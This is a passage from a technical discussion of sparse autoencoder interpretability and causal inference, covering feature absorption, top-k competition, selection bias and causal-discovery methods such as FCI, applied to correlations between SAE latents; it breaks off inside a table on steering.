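In the two-feature example above, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, and the calculation kept the second SAE latent on feature 2's own direction. If that direction can change too, one latent can represent feature 1 alone and the other the sum of both features. This reduces the error to zero with only one latent active at a time, but the latent for feature 1 is then inactive on half of the inputs that contain feature 1.

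*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, which arises when one feature, the child, occurs only where a more general one, the parent, also occurs. Chanin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on four artificial features, with the parent present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The SAE latent for the parent learned to fire only when the child was absent, and the latent for the child learned the sum of both directions.

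| | True features | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 5% | 0% |
| Only the parent active | 20% | 20% |
| Only the child active | 0% | 5% |
| Neither active | 75% | 75% |
| Odds ratio | infinite | 0 |

The strongest possible positive association has become the strongest possible negative one, although the SAE still reconstructs every input almost perfectly. Absorption lowers the training loss because training penalises activity. With separate SAE latents, an input that contains the child needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. With absorption, it needs a single activation of about 1.41 along the combined direction. The directions are also misleading, because the two features are at right angles but the combined direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the parent's.

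Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and looked for SAE latents that track each letter. One latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

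Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and no choice of width or L0 removed it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure counts a case only if the main SAE latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

In this study, the SAE latents for first letters were most accurate with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for the same model. The tasks and the SAEs differ, which may explain the gap. *Sparse but Wrong* also found signs that a given L0 can be too high for some SAE latents and too low for others, so probably no single value is right for every pair of features.

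### Top-k competition

Many SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping the k largest latent activations and setting the rest to zero. Whether a latent fires therefore depends both on its own feature and on how strong the other latents are. This is selection on relative strength, but it discards activations rather than whole inputs.

Suppose that k is 2 and that three features, A, B and C, are independent and each present in half of 24,000 inputs. All three are present in 3,000 inputs, and in each of these the SAE drops the weakest. If each feature is equally likely to be the weakest, each is dropped in 1,000 of these inputs.

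| | Features present | SAE latents firing |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Only A | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Only B | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Neither A nor B | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.49 |

Competition can also create a positive correlation. Suppose that A and B are weak and independent, each present in half of 8,000 inputs, and that a random half of the inputs contain other features strong enough to fill every place. Neither A nor B fires on those 4,000 inputs. The other 4,000 divide equally among inputs with both, only A, only B and neither. In the SAE's activations, both features therefore fire on 1,000 inputs, only A on 1,000, only B on 1,000 and neither on 5,000, which gives an odds ratio of 5. The strong features are a shared cause of A and B not firing in the SAE, although A and B remain independent in the inputs.

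Both distortions occur even if the SAE has learned every direction perfectly, but they should be small if inputs rarely contain more than k active features. Some designs also weaken the competition between latents. BatchTopK SAEs pick the strongest activations across a batch of inputs during training, so an input with many features can use more latents. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold, which removes direct competition. Absorption still occurs in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use this design.

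### Two features on one axis

Superposition can also leave a feature without a working SAE latent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of the features well. Bal then trained top-k SAEs on the network's activations, matched each feature to the SAE latent with the most similar direction, and checked whether that latent fired when the feature was present. Some latents never fired for their feature, even though the directions matched almost perfectly.

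One cause is that the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same axis, and the SAE had learned a single latent for that axis. The latent can take only positive values, so it fired for one feature of the pair and never for the other. Researchers usually ignore the sign when they match directions, so they would assign both features to this latent and conclude that the two always fire together, although Bal generated them independently.

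Bal's other proposed cause is top-k competition, in which stronger latents keep an SAE latent with roughly the right direction from firing. The evidence for this is much weaker. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the matched features in a poorly trained SAE (17 of 22) had a silent SAE latent, meaning one that never fired. But Bal reports a cosine above 0.90, the study's own standard for a match, for only one of the 17. In a more controlled repeat, 18 features met the standard and 3 of them had a silent SAE latent, all because of opposite directions. Only one borderline feature supports competition, and it counted as silent on one computer system but not on another. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 were silent, again for geometric reasons. Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. There, 7 of 83 concepts met a looser standard, and one of the seven had a silent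 SAE latent.

An SAE can also do the reverse and use two latents for one axis. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, where one latent covers the positive values of a quantity and the other covers the negative values. The network may be tracking only that one quantity, even though the pair looks like two features that exclude each other.

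### The analyst's choice of inputs

To work out what an SAE latent represents, researchers often read the inputs that activate it most strongly. Chanin and colleagues warn that these examples may be misleading. They can make two independent properties look correlated. Suppose an SAE latent mixes "French" and "legal", with an activation of 1 for either property alone and 2 for both. If the properties are independent and each is present in 10% of 10,000 documents, about 100 documents will have both. Those documents will activate the latent most strongly, so a researcher who reads only them will always see the two properties together.

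| Documents the analyst reads | Both | Only French | Only legal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 |
| The 1,900 on which the SAE latent fires | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| The 100 with the strongest activations | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The odds ratio is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. In the third row, every document is both French and legal, so an analyst would probably label the SAE latent "French legal text" and never discover that either property alone activates it.

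Selecting prompts by the model's behaviour can also create correlations. Suppose a researcher studying refusals keeps only prompts that the model refuses. The model refuses 90% of prompts that mention both weapons and medicine, 50% of those that mention only one, and 10% of those that mention neither. By the selection formula, keeping only the refusals multiplies the odds ratio between the two topics by (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. If the topics are independent among all prompts, they will be negatively correlated among the refusals. Including the prompts that the model answered, in their original proportions, removes this distortion.

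The format of the inputs can also affect the measured correlations. Bal's test of GPT-2 small used sets of prompts to estimate a direction for each concept. In one version, many prompts about countries used the same eight sentences with only the names changed. In that version, more concepts had the same SAE latent as their closest match, and fewer met the standard for a good match. The repeated wording probably made the estimated directions more alike.

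### Clusters that shrink as SAEs grow

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared seven SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 49,152 latents each. Some pairs of latents fired together more often than they would if they were independent, and many fired together less often. Pairs that fired together more often than expected by chance were less common in wider SAEs.

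Clarke and colleagues also grouped SAE latents into clusters by the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This measure has the same weakness as the activation similarity discussed earlier. It is one third both for the running example (10/30) and for two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs. They linked pairs above a cut-off, chosen so that the largest cluster had at most 200 members. Most latents remained unlinked, and clusters became fewer and smaller as SAE width increased. The cut-off differs between SAEs, so this comparison across widths is less reliable than the comparison with chance.

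The choice of inputs also affected this study. In Gemma 2 2B, many SAE latents fired together on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This alone created strong links between them, so Clarke and colleagues excluded such tokens.

The network was the same throughout, so the changes must come from the SAEs. One explanation is that a wide SAE has room for more specific features, which fire more independently. A narrow SAE may also create links that a wider one would not. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with only 25 latents for 50 features mixed correlated features even at its best L0. But absorption also becomes more common as SAEs get wider, and it prevents latents from firing together even when their features occur together. A fall in co-activation could therefore mean that wider SAEs are more accurate, less accurate, or more accurate about some pairs of features and less about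 others.

### How much co-occurrence an SAE can handle

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) proves that an SAE training method recovers all the true features under stated conditions. One condition limits how often features occur together. Of the inputs that contain feature i, some share also contains feature j. The largest such share over all pairs, ρ₂, must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

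In a test with 256 artificial features, the share of features that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√n, which was 0.0625. The running example is far above this limit because half of the documents with A also contain B. A parent and child feature have the largest possible ρ₂, 1, because every input with the child also contains the parent.

The condition also rules out many independent features. If j is independent of i, j is present in the same share of i's inputs as of all inputs. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 0.01, so a single feature present in 2% of inputs would break the condition, and real text contains many properties more common than that.

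However, an SAE may still recover the features when this condition for guaranteed recovery isn't met. The 50-feature test in *Sparse but Wrong* almost certainly violates the condition, since 1/√n is about 0.14 and the most common feature was present in about a third of inputs, but the SAE with the correct L0 learned every feature. That test was easier in one respect, because its features were at right angles, while Chen, Sheen and colleagues packed 256 features into 48 dimensions. So high co-occurrence doesn't necessarily make an SAE wrong, but the best available guarantee that the SAE is right no longer covers the features whose correlations need explaining.

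### Dependence that belongs to the network

Some of the dependence between SAE latents must come from the network itself, because correlated data can shape the network's directions. An SAE whose latents were all independent would therefore misrepresent the network.

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens are artefacts of training. They removed the dimensions spanned by these latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training created such latents regardless of its input, the new SAE should have had about as many, but it had almost none. Removing the dimensions spanned by an equal number of less active latents had no such effect. Results were similar for two SAE sizes. This is strong evidence that the frequent activity comes from the network, but Sun and colleagues did not test correlations between latents.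 A researcher could test these by removing the dimensions that a correlated group spans and checking whether a new SAE produces a similar group from the rest.

The clusters that Clarke and colleagues found are often meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of". Both fire on phrases in between, and the second becomes stronger relative to the first as the text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". In GPT-2 small, SAE latents for different meanings of "how" fire together when the meaning is unclear. An error in the SAE would be unlikely to produce such orderly patterns, though the researchers chose which clusters to examine.

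Other SAE designs try to represent related features without forcing them apart. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, which chooses latents one at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

MP-SAE prevents one kind of false co-activation by subtracting each feature it picks before looking for the next. Suppose that features A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that an input contains only A, with strength 1. An encoder that measures how well the input matches each direction gives 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so both may fire. A threshold above 0.6 would stop B from firing here, but it would also miss B when B is present with a strength of 0.5. MP-SAE picks A and subtracts it, which leaves nothing of the input, so B does not fire.

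One test of MP-SAE used artificial concepts arranged in a tree. Concepts on the same level had similar directions, and concepts on different levels were at right angles. MP-SAE preserved both patterns, while the other SAEs in the test, including one designed for hierarchies, did not. MP-SAE may still introduce some dependence between features, because each choice affects the next. After it subtracts a chosen feature's contribution, the remainder is at right angles to that feature, so MP-SAE is less likely to choose a feature with a similar direction next.

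### Checks

A researcher who finds a correlation between two SAE latents can repeat the measurement in several ways.

| Check | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vary L0 | mixing from too few active SAE latents | absorption, which occurs across a wide range of L0 |
| Vary the width | links that exist only because a narrow SAE mixes features | absorption, which increases with width |
| Retrain from new random seeds | accidents of a single training run | distortions that training rewards, since these will recur |
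| Compare types of SAE | top-k competition | absorption, which affects several types |
| Use random, unfiltered inputs | links from the analyst's choice of examples | errors in the SAE itself |
| Replace the SAE latents with classifiers trained on labelled data | absorption and competition | properties that nobody has labelled |

When varying L0, it is better to train each SAE separately or to start with a high L0 and lower it. In the 50-feature test, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to the correct 11 learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

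Chen, Sheen and colleagues trained several types of SAE on the same language model, each three times with different random seeds, and counted how many latents had a close match in both other runs. Top-k SAEs had the fewest such latents. SAEs that penalise the total size of the activations were more consistent, but this penalty also encourages absorption, so agreement between runs does not guarantee accuracy.

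Another problem is that some of the many possible correlations will arise by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an SAE latent's activations. It has the same correlations with the other SAE latents as the original, but the researcher generates it without using the label to be predicted. A classifier then receives all the originals and all the knockoffs, and each SAE latent j gets the score

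W_j = |weight of the original| − |weight of its knockoff|

If an SAE latent adds no information about the label, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many scores above t are false discoveries. To aim for at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

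Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Of 512 SAE latents, the method selected 129 as informative about whether a review was positive. A latent can fail the test because its signal is weak or because other latents already carry the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious doesn't follow. The 512 were also the most active of 32,768 latents, so the proportion may be different for the rest. The 10% limit is approximate because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are mostly zero.

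The knockoff test looks for links between an SAE latent and a label, but a researcher could use a second SAE latent as the label. The test would then select latents that help predict the second latent beyond what all the others already predict. This would remove many chance and indirect links, but not links that the SAE creates. If absorption keeps the latent for birds from firing whenever the latent for owls fires, that pattern is a real regularity in the SAE's output, so a knockoff test could well confirm it.

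## Whether activation data alone can tell the explanations apart

Even with the measurement problems solved, knowing exactly how often two features fire together is not enough to explain the link. The table in the running example fits a shared cause, a direct cause and a filter equally well. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013; first presented in 1995) shows that the problem is general. If an analyst knows only that A and B are dependent, no causal conclusion holds across all the graphs that fit. These include graphs with either feature causing the other, a hidden shared cause, selection on both features, and endless mixtures of these.

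Graded activations contain more information than a yes-or-no table, but an analyst needs stronger assumptions to use it. Suppose B equals a multiple of A plus noise that is independent of A, and neither A nor the noise is normally distributed. If we subtract the best straight-line prediction of B from A, the remainder is independent of A. If we predict A from B instead, the remainder is uncorrelated with B but still depends on it, so an analyst can infer the direction of causation. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) notes that a hidden shared cause breaks this argument because it adds a further component to both variables. Measuring additional features is usually a more useful way to allow for hidden causes and selection.

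### What a third and fourth feature add

Three features are enough to rule out some causal graphs, if there are no hidden causes or selection. Suppose A and C are dependent but become independent when we hold B fixed. Then B could be a step between them or their shared cause, but it can't be a collider. If B were a collider, A and C would be independent until we held B fixed.

With four features, activation data can distinguish selection from hidden causes. If A, B, C and D are placed at the corners of a square, in that order, the links between neighbours can either all come from selection or all come from hidden causes.

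In one corpus, the features start out independent, and each occurs in half of all documents. Each side of the square then has a filter that keeps every document with both or neither of that side's two features, and one in three of the rest. In the other corpus, which is unfiltered, each side has its own hidden variable, present in half of all documents. A feature occurs if at least one of the two hidden variables next to it is present.

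| Odds ratio | Four filters | Four hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, such as A and B | 14.9 | 5 |
| Opposite corners A and C | 7.7 | 1 |
| A and C, among documents with both B and D | 1 | 0 |

In the filtered corpus, A and C are linked only through B and D, so their correlation disappears when we hold B and D fixed. In the other corpus, A and C share no cause, but B and D are colliders, so holding them fixed creates a correlation between A and C. Dai and colleagues use the filtered pattern as an example in which selection must be present. In that pattern, A and C are independent given B and D, B and D are independent given A and C, and no other independences hold.

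That conclusion depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the shape of the causal graph. Park's hidden-class model can fit any joint distribution of yes-or-no concepts if it has enough classes, so it could fit the filtered corpus. But its probabilities would have to balance exactly to make A and C independent at every value of B and D. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences. Spirtes and colleagues cite proofs that these coincidences have probability zero in some common kinds of model if one picks the parameters at random from a continuous range.

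### What FCI recovers

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm applies this reasoning to larger sets of variables. Like the PC algorithm described earlier, it removes the edge between two variables if holding others fixed makes them independent. It then identifies colliders and infers which other directions follow from them. Spirtes and colleagues proved that FCI still gives correct results under selection if one interprets its output more cautiously.

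Each end of an edge in the output has a mark. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) explains how to read these marks when hidden causes and selection may both be present. "Causes" here includes indirect causes.

| Mark at A's end of an edge between A and B | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Arrowhead | A causes neither B nor selection |
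| Tail | A causes B, or selection, or both |
| Circle | the independences do not settle which |

An edge with two tails shows that there is selection, because A and B can't each cause the other in a graph without loops. All four edges of the filtered square have two tails. For the running example, which has only two features, FCI returns an edge with a circle at each end.

An edge with two arrowheads shows that neither feature causes the other, but Spirtes and colleagues give a case in which the two features have no hidden shared cause either. This can happen when selection acts on hidden variables. For example, a writer's education might influence one feature and a publisher's budget the other, while both affect the chance that a crawler collects the page.

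Even an ordinary arrow from A to B can be ambiguous, since the tail may mean only that A influences selection. Other edges sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that A and B are independent, that both correlate with C, and that D correlates with all three but becomes independent of A and B when we hold C fixed. FCI then puts arrowheads at C on the edges from A and B, which means that C does not influence selection. The tail at C on the edge to D must therefore mean that C causes D. This holds for any hidden causes and selection rules, provided the independences are real and faithfulness holds.

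An SAE with tens of thousands of latents is far too large for FCI, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Spirtes and colleagues could often run it on up to 100 simulated variables when there were few links between them. Colombo and colleagues developed a faster version that holds fewer variables fixed at a time but sometimes gives less informative results. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2026) proposes an algorithm that looks only for the direct causes and effects of one chosen variable, which would suit research on a single SAE latent.

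Rare features are a problem for all of these methods. If A, B and D are independent and each occurs in 1% of documents, about 100 documents in a corpus of a million contain both B and D, and only about one of those also contains A. A test on these 100 documents would have almost no chance of detecting a link between A and C.

### Using the order of events

Knowing the order of events removes some of the ambiguity, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, use this to identify selection from observations alone. They consider a sequence of variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and define three kinds of link between an earlier variable X_i and a later one X_j:

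- In a selection pair, X_i → S ← X_j, and the data include only cases in which S meets some criterion.
- In a direct relation, X_i → X_j.
- In a confounded pair, X_i ← C → X_j, where C is a hidden shared cause.

A shopper who buys a painting, a steak, a watch and a salad illustrates three explanations for correlation: a hidden shared cause, selection and a direct relation. Wealth is a hidden shared cause of buying the painting and the watch. The steak and the salad are correlated through selection, because the dataset includes only people with a healthy lifestyle, and a balanced diet contributes to that lifestyle. They are also directly related, since the shopper buys the salad to balance the steak.

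Zheng and colleagues use a third variable, X_k, to tell a selection pair from a direct relation. X_k comes between the two variables, usually just before X_j. It must be linked to X_j but have no link of its own to X_i. If X_i causes X_j, then X_j is a collider between X_i and X_k. If selection links X_i and X_j, the path is X_i → S ← X_j ← X_k. The collider on this path is S, which the dataset already holds fixed, so X_i and X_k are dependent until we also hold X_j fixed.

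| Link between X_i and X_j | X_i and X_k | X_i and X_k with X_j held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct relation | independent | dependent |
| Selection pair | dependent | independent |
| Both | dependent | dependent |

The actual tests also hold other variables fixed to block any remaining paths. Time order rules out X_j causing X_k or X_i, which would change the pattern.

A confounded pair initially looks like a direct relation, because both have an arrow into X_j. The algorithm separates them by checking how X_j relates to X_(i−1), the variable just before X_i. With a hidden shared cause C, the path is X_(i−1) → X_i ← C → X_j, so X_(i−1) and X_j are independent but become dependent when we hold X_i fixed. If X_i affects X_j directly, X_(i−1) and X_j are dependent, and holding X_i fixed makes them independent.

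Zheng and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. Both assume faithfulness, a large enough sample and causes that come before their effects. The simpler theorem also assumes no hidden shared causes and restricts the links near each pair. For a selection pair, X_j must have a link to the variable just before it and can't have several direct causes from further back in the sequence, and X_i must have no link to the variable just after X_j. Without such limits, the test may have no suitable X_k, or other paths may keep X_i and X_k dependent no matter which variables are held fixed.

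The other theorem allows hidden shared causes but adds restrictions. For example, a confounded pair can't also be a selection pair, and neither of its members can belong to another confounded pair or to a direct relation that skips part of the sequence. Hidden causes and selection variables also can't influence each other directly. This excludes the earlier example in which education and budget affect which pages a crawler collects.

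In simulations with 8 to 20 variables and 10,000 selected samples, the algorithm identified all three kinds of link well when the conditions held. When they did not, it still found almost all the direct relations between neighbours but mislabelled some confounded pairs as direct relations. It needs far fewer tests than FCI and processed about 600 variables in an hour. The simulated relationships were linear with normally distributed noise, so these results provide little evidence about how the algorithm would perform on features that are usually zero.

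Zheng and colleagues also applied the algorithm to recordings of the Eagles' "Hotel California" and César Franck's "Panis Angelicus", treating each segment of one or two bars as a variable. In two guitar parts from "Hotel California", it labelled the first and fifth bars a selection pair, which the researchers connect to the Andalusian cadence, a common chord progression. This is weak evidence that the method detects selection in real data, because the samples were different frequencies within the same clip, not different pieces of music, and nobody has a record of the versions the composers rejected. A composer's plan for the whole song could also be a shared cause of both bars.

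### Ranks of covariances

Independence tests can't distinguish the explanations if every pair of variables remains dependent no matter which other variables are held fixed. Dai and colleagues look for a different kind of evidence in the covariances, which measure how much pairs of variables vary together.

Suppose a hidden variable with variance 1 influences X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ with strengths a₁ to a₄, and nothing else links them. The covariance of X_i and X_j is then a_i × a_j. Arrange the covariances of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ and X₄ in a block:

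| | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | a₁a₃ | a₁a₄ |
| X₂ | a₂a₃ | a₂a₄ |

The rows are proportional, so the block has rank 1. Four variables that all influence one another directly would generally give a block of rank 2. The ranks can therefore reveal the hidden variable even though no two of the four variables are independent.

Dai and colleagues found that selection can leave the same trace. They started with four independent, normally distributed variables and kept only the cases in which X₁ − 2X₂ + 3X₃ − 4X₄ was between 3 and 10. The distribution of the remaining cases is complicated, but the block still has rank 1. A short calculation shows why. If each variable has variance 1 and its weight in the sum is λ_i, the covariance among the kept cases is

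λ_i λ_j × (V′ − V) / V²

where V is the variance of the sum before selection and V′ is its variance afterwards. In their example, V is 30 and V′ is about 3.5, so each covariance is about −0.029 times the product of the two weights. The rank reveals that all the dependence passes through one quantity, but not whether that quantity is a hidden cause or a selection score.

In this simple case, the signs of the covariances can distinguish selection from a hidden cause, even though the rank can't. With one hidden cause, the product of the three covariances among X₁, X₂ and X₃ is a square, so it is positive. A filter that keeps a single range of scores makes V′ smaller than V, so the product is negative. If the filter keeps both extremes instead, V′ can be larger than V, and selection then looks exactly like a hidden cause.

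Ranks alone can separate the two explanations in some larger graphs. Dai and colleagues give examples in which adding selection produces ranks that no graph without selection could produce. They have not identified all such cases. Their theory requires a linear model with normal noise before selection, and a selection rule that uses weighted sums of the variables.

A more practical version works when each hidden variable has at least two measurements, such as answers to several survey questions about the same attitude. The ranks then show which hidden variables are independent, and FCI can use those results as if it had observed the hidden variables directly. In World Values Survey data for Canada, China and Germany, the output had a tail at social trust, so trust may influence who completes the survey. Separately trained SAEs could similarly provide several measurements of each feature,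 but the method needs each measurement to depend only on its own hidden variable, and SAEs often share errors such as absorption.

### When the difference does not matter

Chen and colleagues use the same double-headed edge for a hidden shared cause and for selection, which is enough for many questions about the selected population. For example, analysts often estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing people with the same value of another variable, such as age, and then averaging over its values. If the graph permits this adjustment, it is valid whether a double-headed edge represents a hidden shared cause or selection.

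They apply this to records of COVID-19 patients in China and Italy, in which age and country were correlated. An arrow from country to age would imply that moving people to Italy changes how old they are. The double-headed edge avoids that implication and also allows for the possibility that age and country both affected who became infected and entered the records. An analyst can then study the effect of country on the death rate among recorded patients without knowing exactly how the selection worked.

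The earlier car mechanic example shows what the shared symbol leaves out. Chen and colleagues model each part of the car at two times. B₀ and E₀ are the states of the battery and the starter when the driver first turns the key, and S₀ records whether the car starts. B₁, E₁ and S₁ are the same variables later, in the garage, which receives only cars that failed to start. The simplified model describes the cars in the garage directly and omits the selection step.

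The later variables, B₁ and E₁, keep their meaning under intervention, because nothing the mechanic does can change which cars have already arrived. The model therefore gives the right answer, about 47%, for the share that will start if she charges every battery. B₀ and E₀ do not keep their meaning, because intervening on them changes which cars arrive. If someone had charged every battery before the drivers turned their keys, the cars with only a flat battery would have started and never come to the garage. All the cars there would have a broken starter, and none would start. Setting B₀ to "charged" in the simplified model still gives 47%, because the model calculates what share of the cars that actually failed would have started with a charged battery.

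The same problem affects every variable that influences selection, even indirectly. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary model without a selection step can avoid this problem. FCI can sometimes help, because an arrowhead at a variable shows that the variable does not influence selection. For a language model, the raw web pages correspond to B₀ and E₀, and the activations of the finished network correspond to B₁ and E₁. A researcher therefore needs to know whether selection produced a link in order to predict the effect of changing a filter, but may not need to know this to study only the finished network.

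This does not contradict Zheng and colleagues. They can separate selection from hidden causes because they assume more, including a time order, few links, and no direct influence between hidden causes and selection variables.

### Why networks strain these assumptions

The most serious obstacle is that a network's layers compute their activations by fixed rules. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a causal model in which all the randomness comes from the input. Fixed rules can violate faithfulness, as an example in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows. Suppose X → Y → Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Holding X fixed also fixes Y, so Y and Z look independent, and the PC algorithm removes the true edge between them. Holding Y fixed makes X and Z independent, so the algorithm also removes the edge between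 X and Z, leaving Z with no connections.

This would happen exactly if X, Y and Z were complete activation vectors from successive layers. A few SAE latents contain much less information than a whole layer, so the rest of the layer acts somewhat like noise. But language models often carry a feature almost unchanged from one layer to the next. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that nearly indistinguishable variables tend to have nearly deterministic relationships. If an analyst includes two near-copies of a feature, controlling for one can hide the other's real effects.

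Choosing SAE latents from a single layer avoids the near-copies, but the arrows then can't represent causal steps in the computation. Features in the same layer at the same position can't cause one another, because the network computes them all from earlier layers.

Selection can also break faithfulness. In a variation on an example from Chen and colleagues, feature A causes feature B on pages from one website, and B never occurs anywhere else. If a developer removes that website, the remaining data contain no evidence of the causal link.

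Errors in SAE latents cause a different problem. In the running example's fork, A and B are independent once we hold the shared cause C fixed. Suppose an SAE latent for C fires on 80% of the documents that contain C and on no others. Out of 1,000 documents, it doesn't fire on 680. Of these, 20 have both A and B, 20 have only A, 20 have only B, and 620 have neither, so the odds ratio is 31, up from the original 7. An analyst who trusted this latent would wrongly conclude that C doesn't explain the correlation.

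Most independence tests assume that the samples don't depend on each other, but all the tokens in a document share its topic and author. Treating 500 tokens from each of 1,000 documents as 500,000 independent samples would make many chance correlations look significant. Activations also depend on the text that a researcher runs through the network, and that text may not have passed through the filters used on the training data. To look for selection in the training data, the researcher would need a sample of those data, or perhaps text generated by the model, which should reproduce many of the same correlations.

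### Tests on SAE latents

Nobody seems to have run FCI, or any other test that allows for selection, on SAE latents. Kong and colleagues used the PC algorithm, which does not allow for selection, to link the features of an image generator.

The closest work on language models is *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* by Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026). They trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a linear model in which the 64 most frequently active SAE latents predict one another without loops, and interpreted the weights as causal links. They report that ablating latents with many outgoing links has 5.7 times as much effect on their neighbours as ablating random ones.

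Meherab and colleagues computed the ablations inside their fitted model and never changed GPT-2's activations, so the result is not evidence of causation in the network. In the fitted model, an SAE latent without outgoing links can't affect anything, and many of the random latents had none, which largely guaranteed a high score. The method also doesn't account for hidden causes or selection.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses independence tests to check whether a small set of SAE latents contains all the information about a treatment that the full set does. The paper's aim is to adjust for differences between texts rather than to explain why the latents correlate, but it shows that such tests are practical.

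The test by Zheng and colleagues would probably fail if applied directly to ordinary text. The passages of a document would be the sequence, but a quality filter usually scores the whole document, so every passage influences selection and none can serve as the unlinked third variable. The document's topic would also link all the passages.

A test based on signs seems more feasible. Three features can't all be negatively correlated with one another if a single yes-or-no cause is their only link. If the cause makes A more likely and B less likely, C must move in the same direction as one of them or not depend on the cause at all. But a filter can easily make all three correlations negative. Suppose correct spelling, formal vocabulary and long sentences are independent, and each occurs in half of all documents. A filter scores each document by adding one point for each feature, plus normal noise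 with variance 1, and keeps those that score above 2.5. Among the kept documents, the odds ratio between every pair of features falls from 1 to about 0.52.

A researcher could check this on real text as follows:

1. Take a corpus before quality filtering and label the three features in each document, preferably with classifiers trained on labelled data as well as with SAE latents.
2. Measure the three correlations, counting each document once.
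3. Apply a known filter and measure them again, varying how strict it is and how many rejected documents it keeps at random.
4. If the test reliably detects the known filter, apply it to a corpus whose filter is unknown.

Three negative correlations would rule out a single yes-or-no shared cause, but not every alternative to selection. They could also arise if each document had one of three hidden topics and each feature belonged to a different topic, or if the features directly suppressed one another. Positive correlations would not show which explanation is right, because a real shared cause may outweigh the filter, and keeping some rejected documents can reverse the filter's effect.

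Comparing several corpora would strengthen the test. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) looks for variables subject to hidden causes or selection by checking whether the relationships between variables change together across environments. Web crawls with different filters could serve as the environments. But they also differ in topics and sources, so a researcher would have to compare documents of the same kind before attributing any difference to the filters.

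## What steering and ablation can settle

When features A and B fire together, a researcher can ask whether the network uses A to produce B and why A and B were correlated in the training data. Steering and ablation can answer the first question because they change A inside the network while the input stays the same. They can't directly answer the second because the training data were complete before the experiment began. Steering results give some evidence about the data, but less than one might expect.

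### One network from three histories

In the running example, the effect of adding A to every document depends on which history produced the correlation between A and B.

Suppose a language model reads the part of each document where A may occur and has to predict whether B will follow. All three histories produce the same table, so the best prediction in each case is 50% if A is present and 12.5% if it is absent. Training pushes the model towards these numbers. If steering imitates the natural presence of A, turning A on should therefore raise the predicted chance of B from 12.5% to 50% in all three cases.

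| History | B after adding A to every document | Model's prediction of B after steering A on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 20% | 50% |
| Direct cause, A → B | 50% | 50% |
| Selection, A added after the filter | 20% | 50% |
| Selection, A added before the filter | 50% | 50% |

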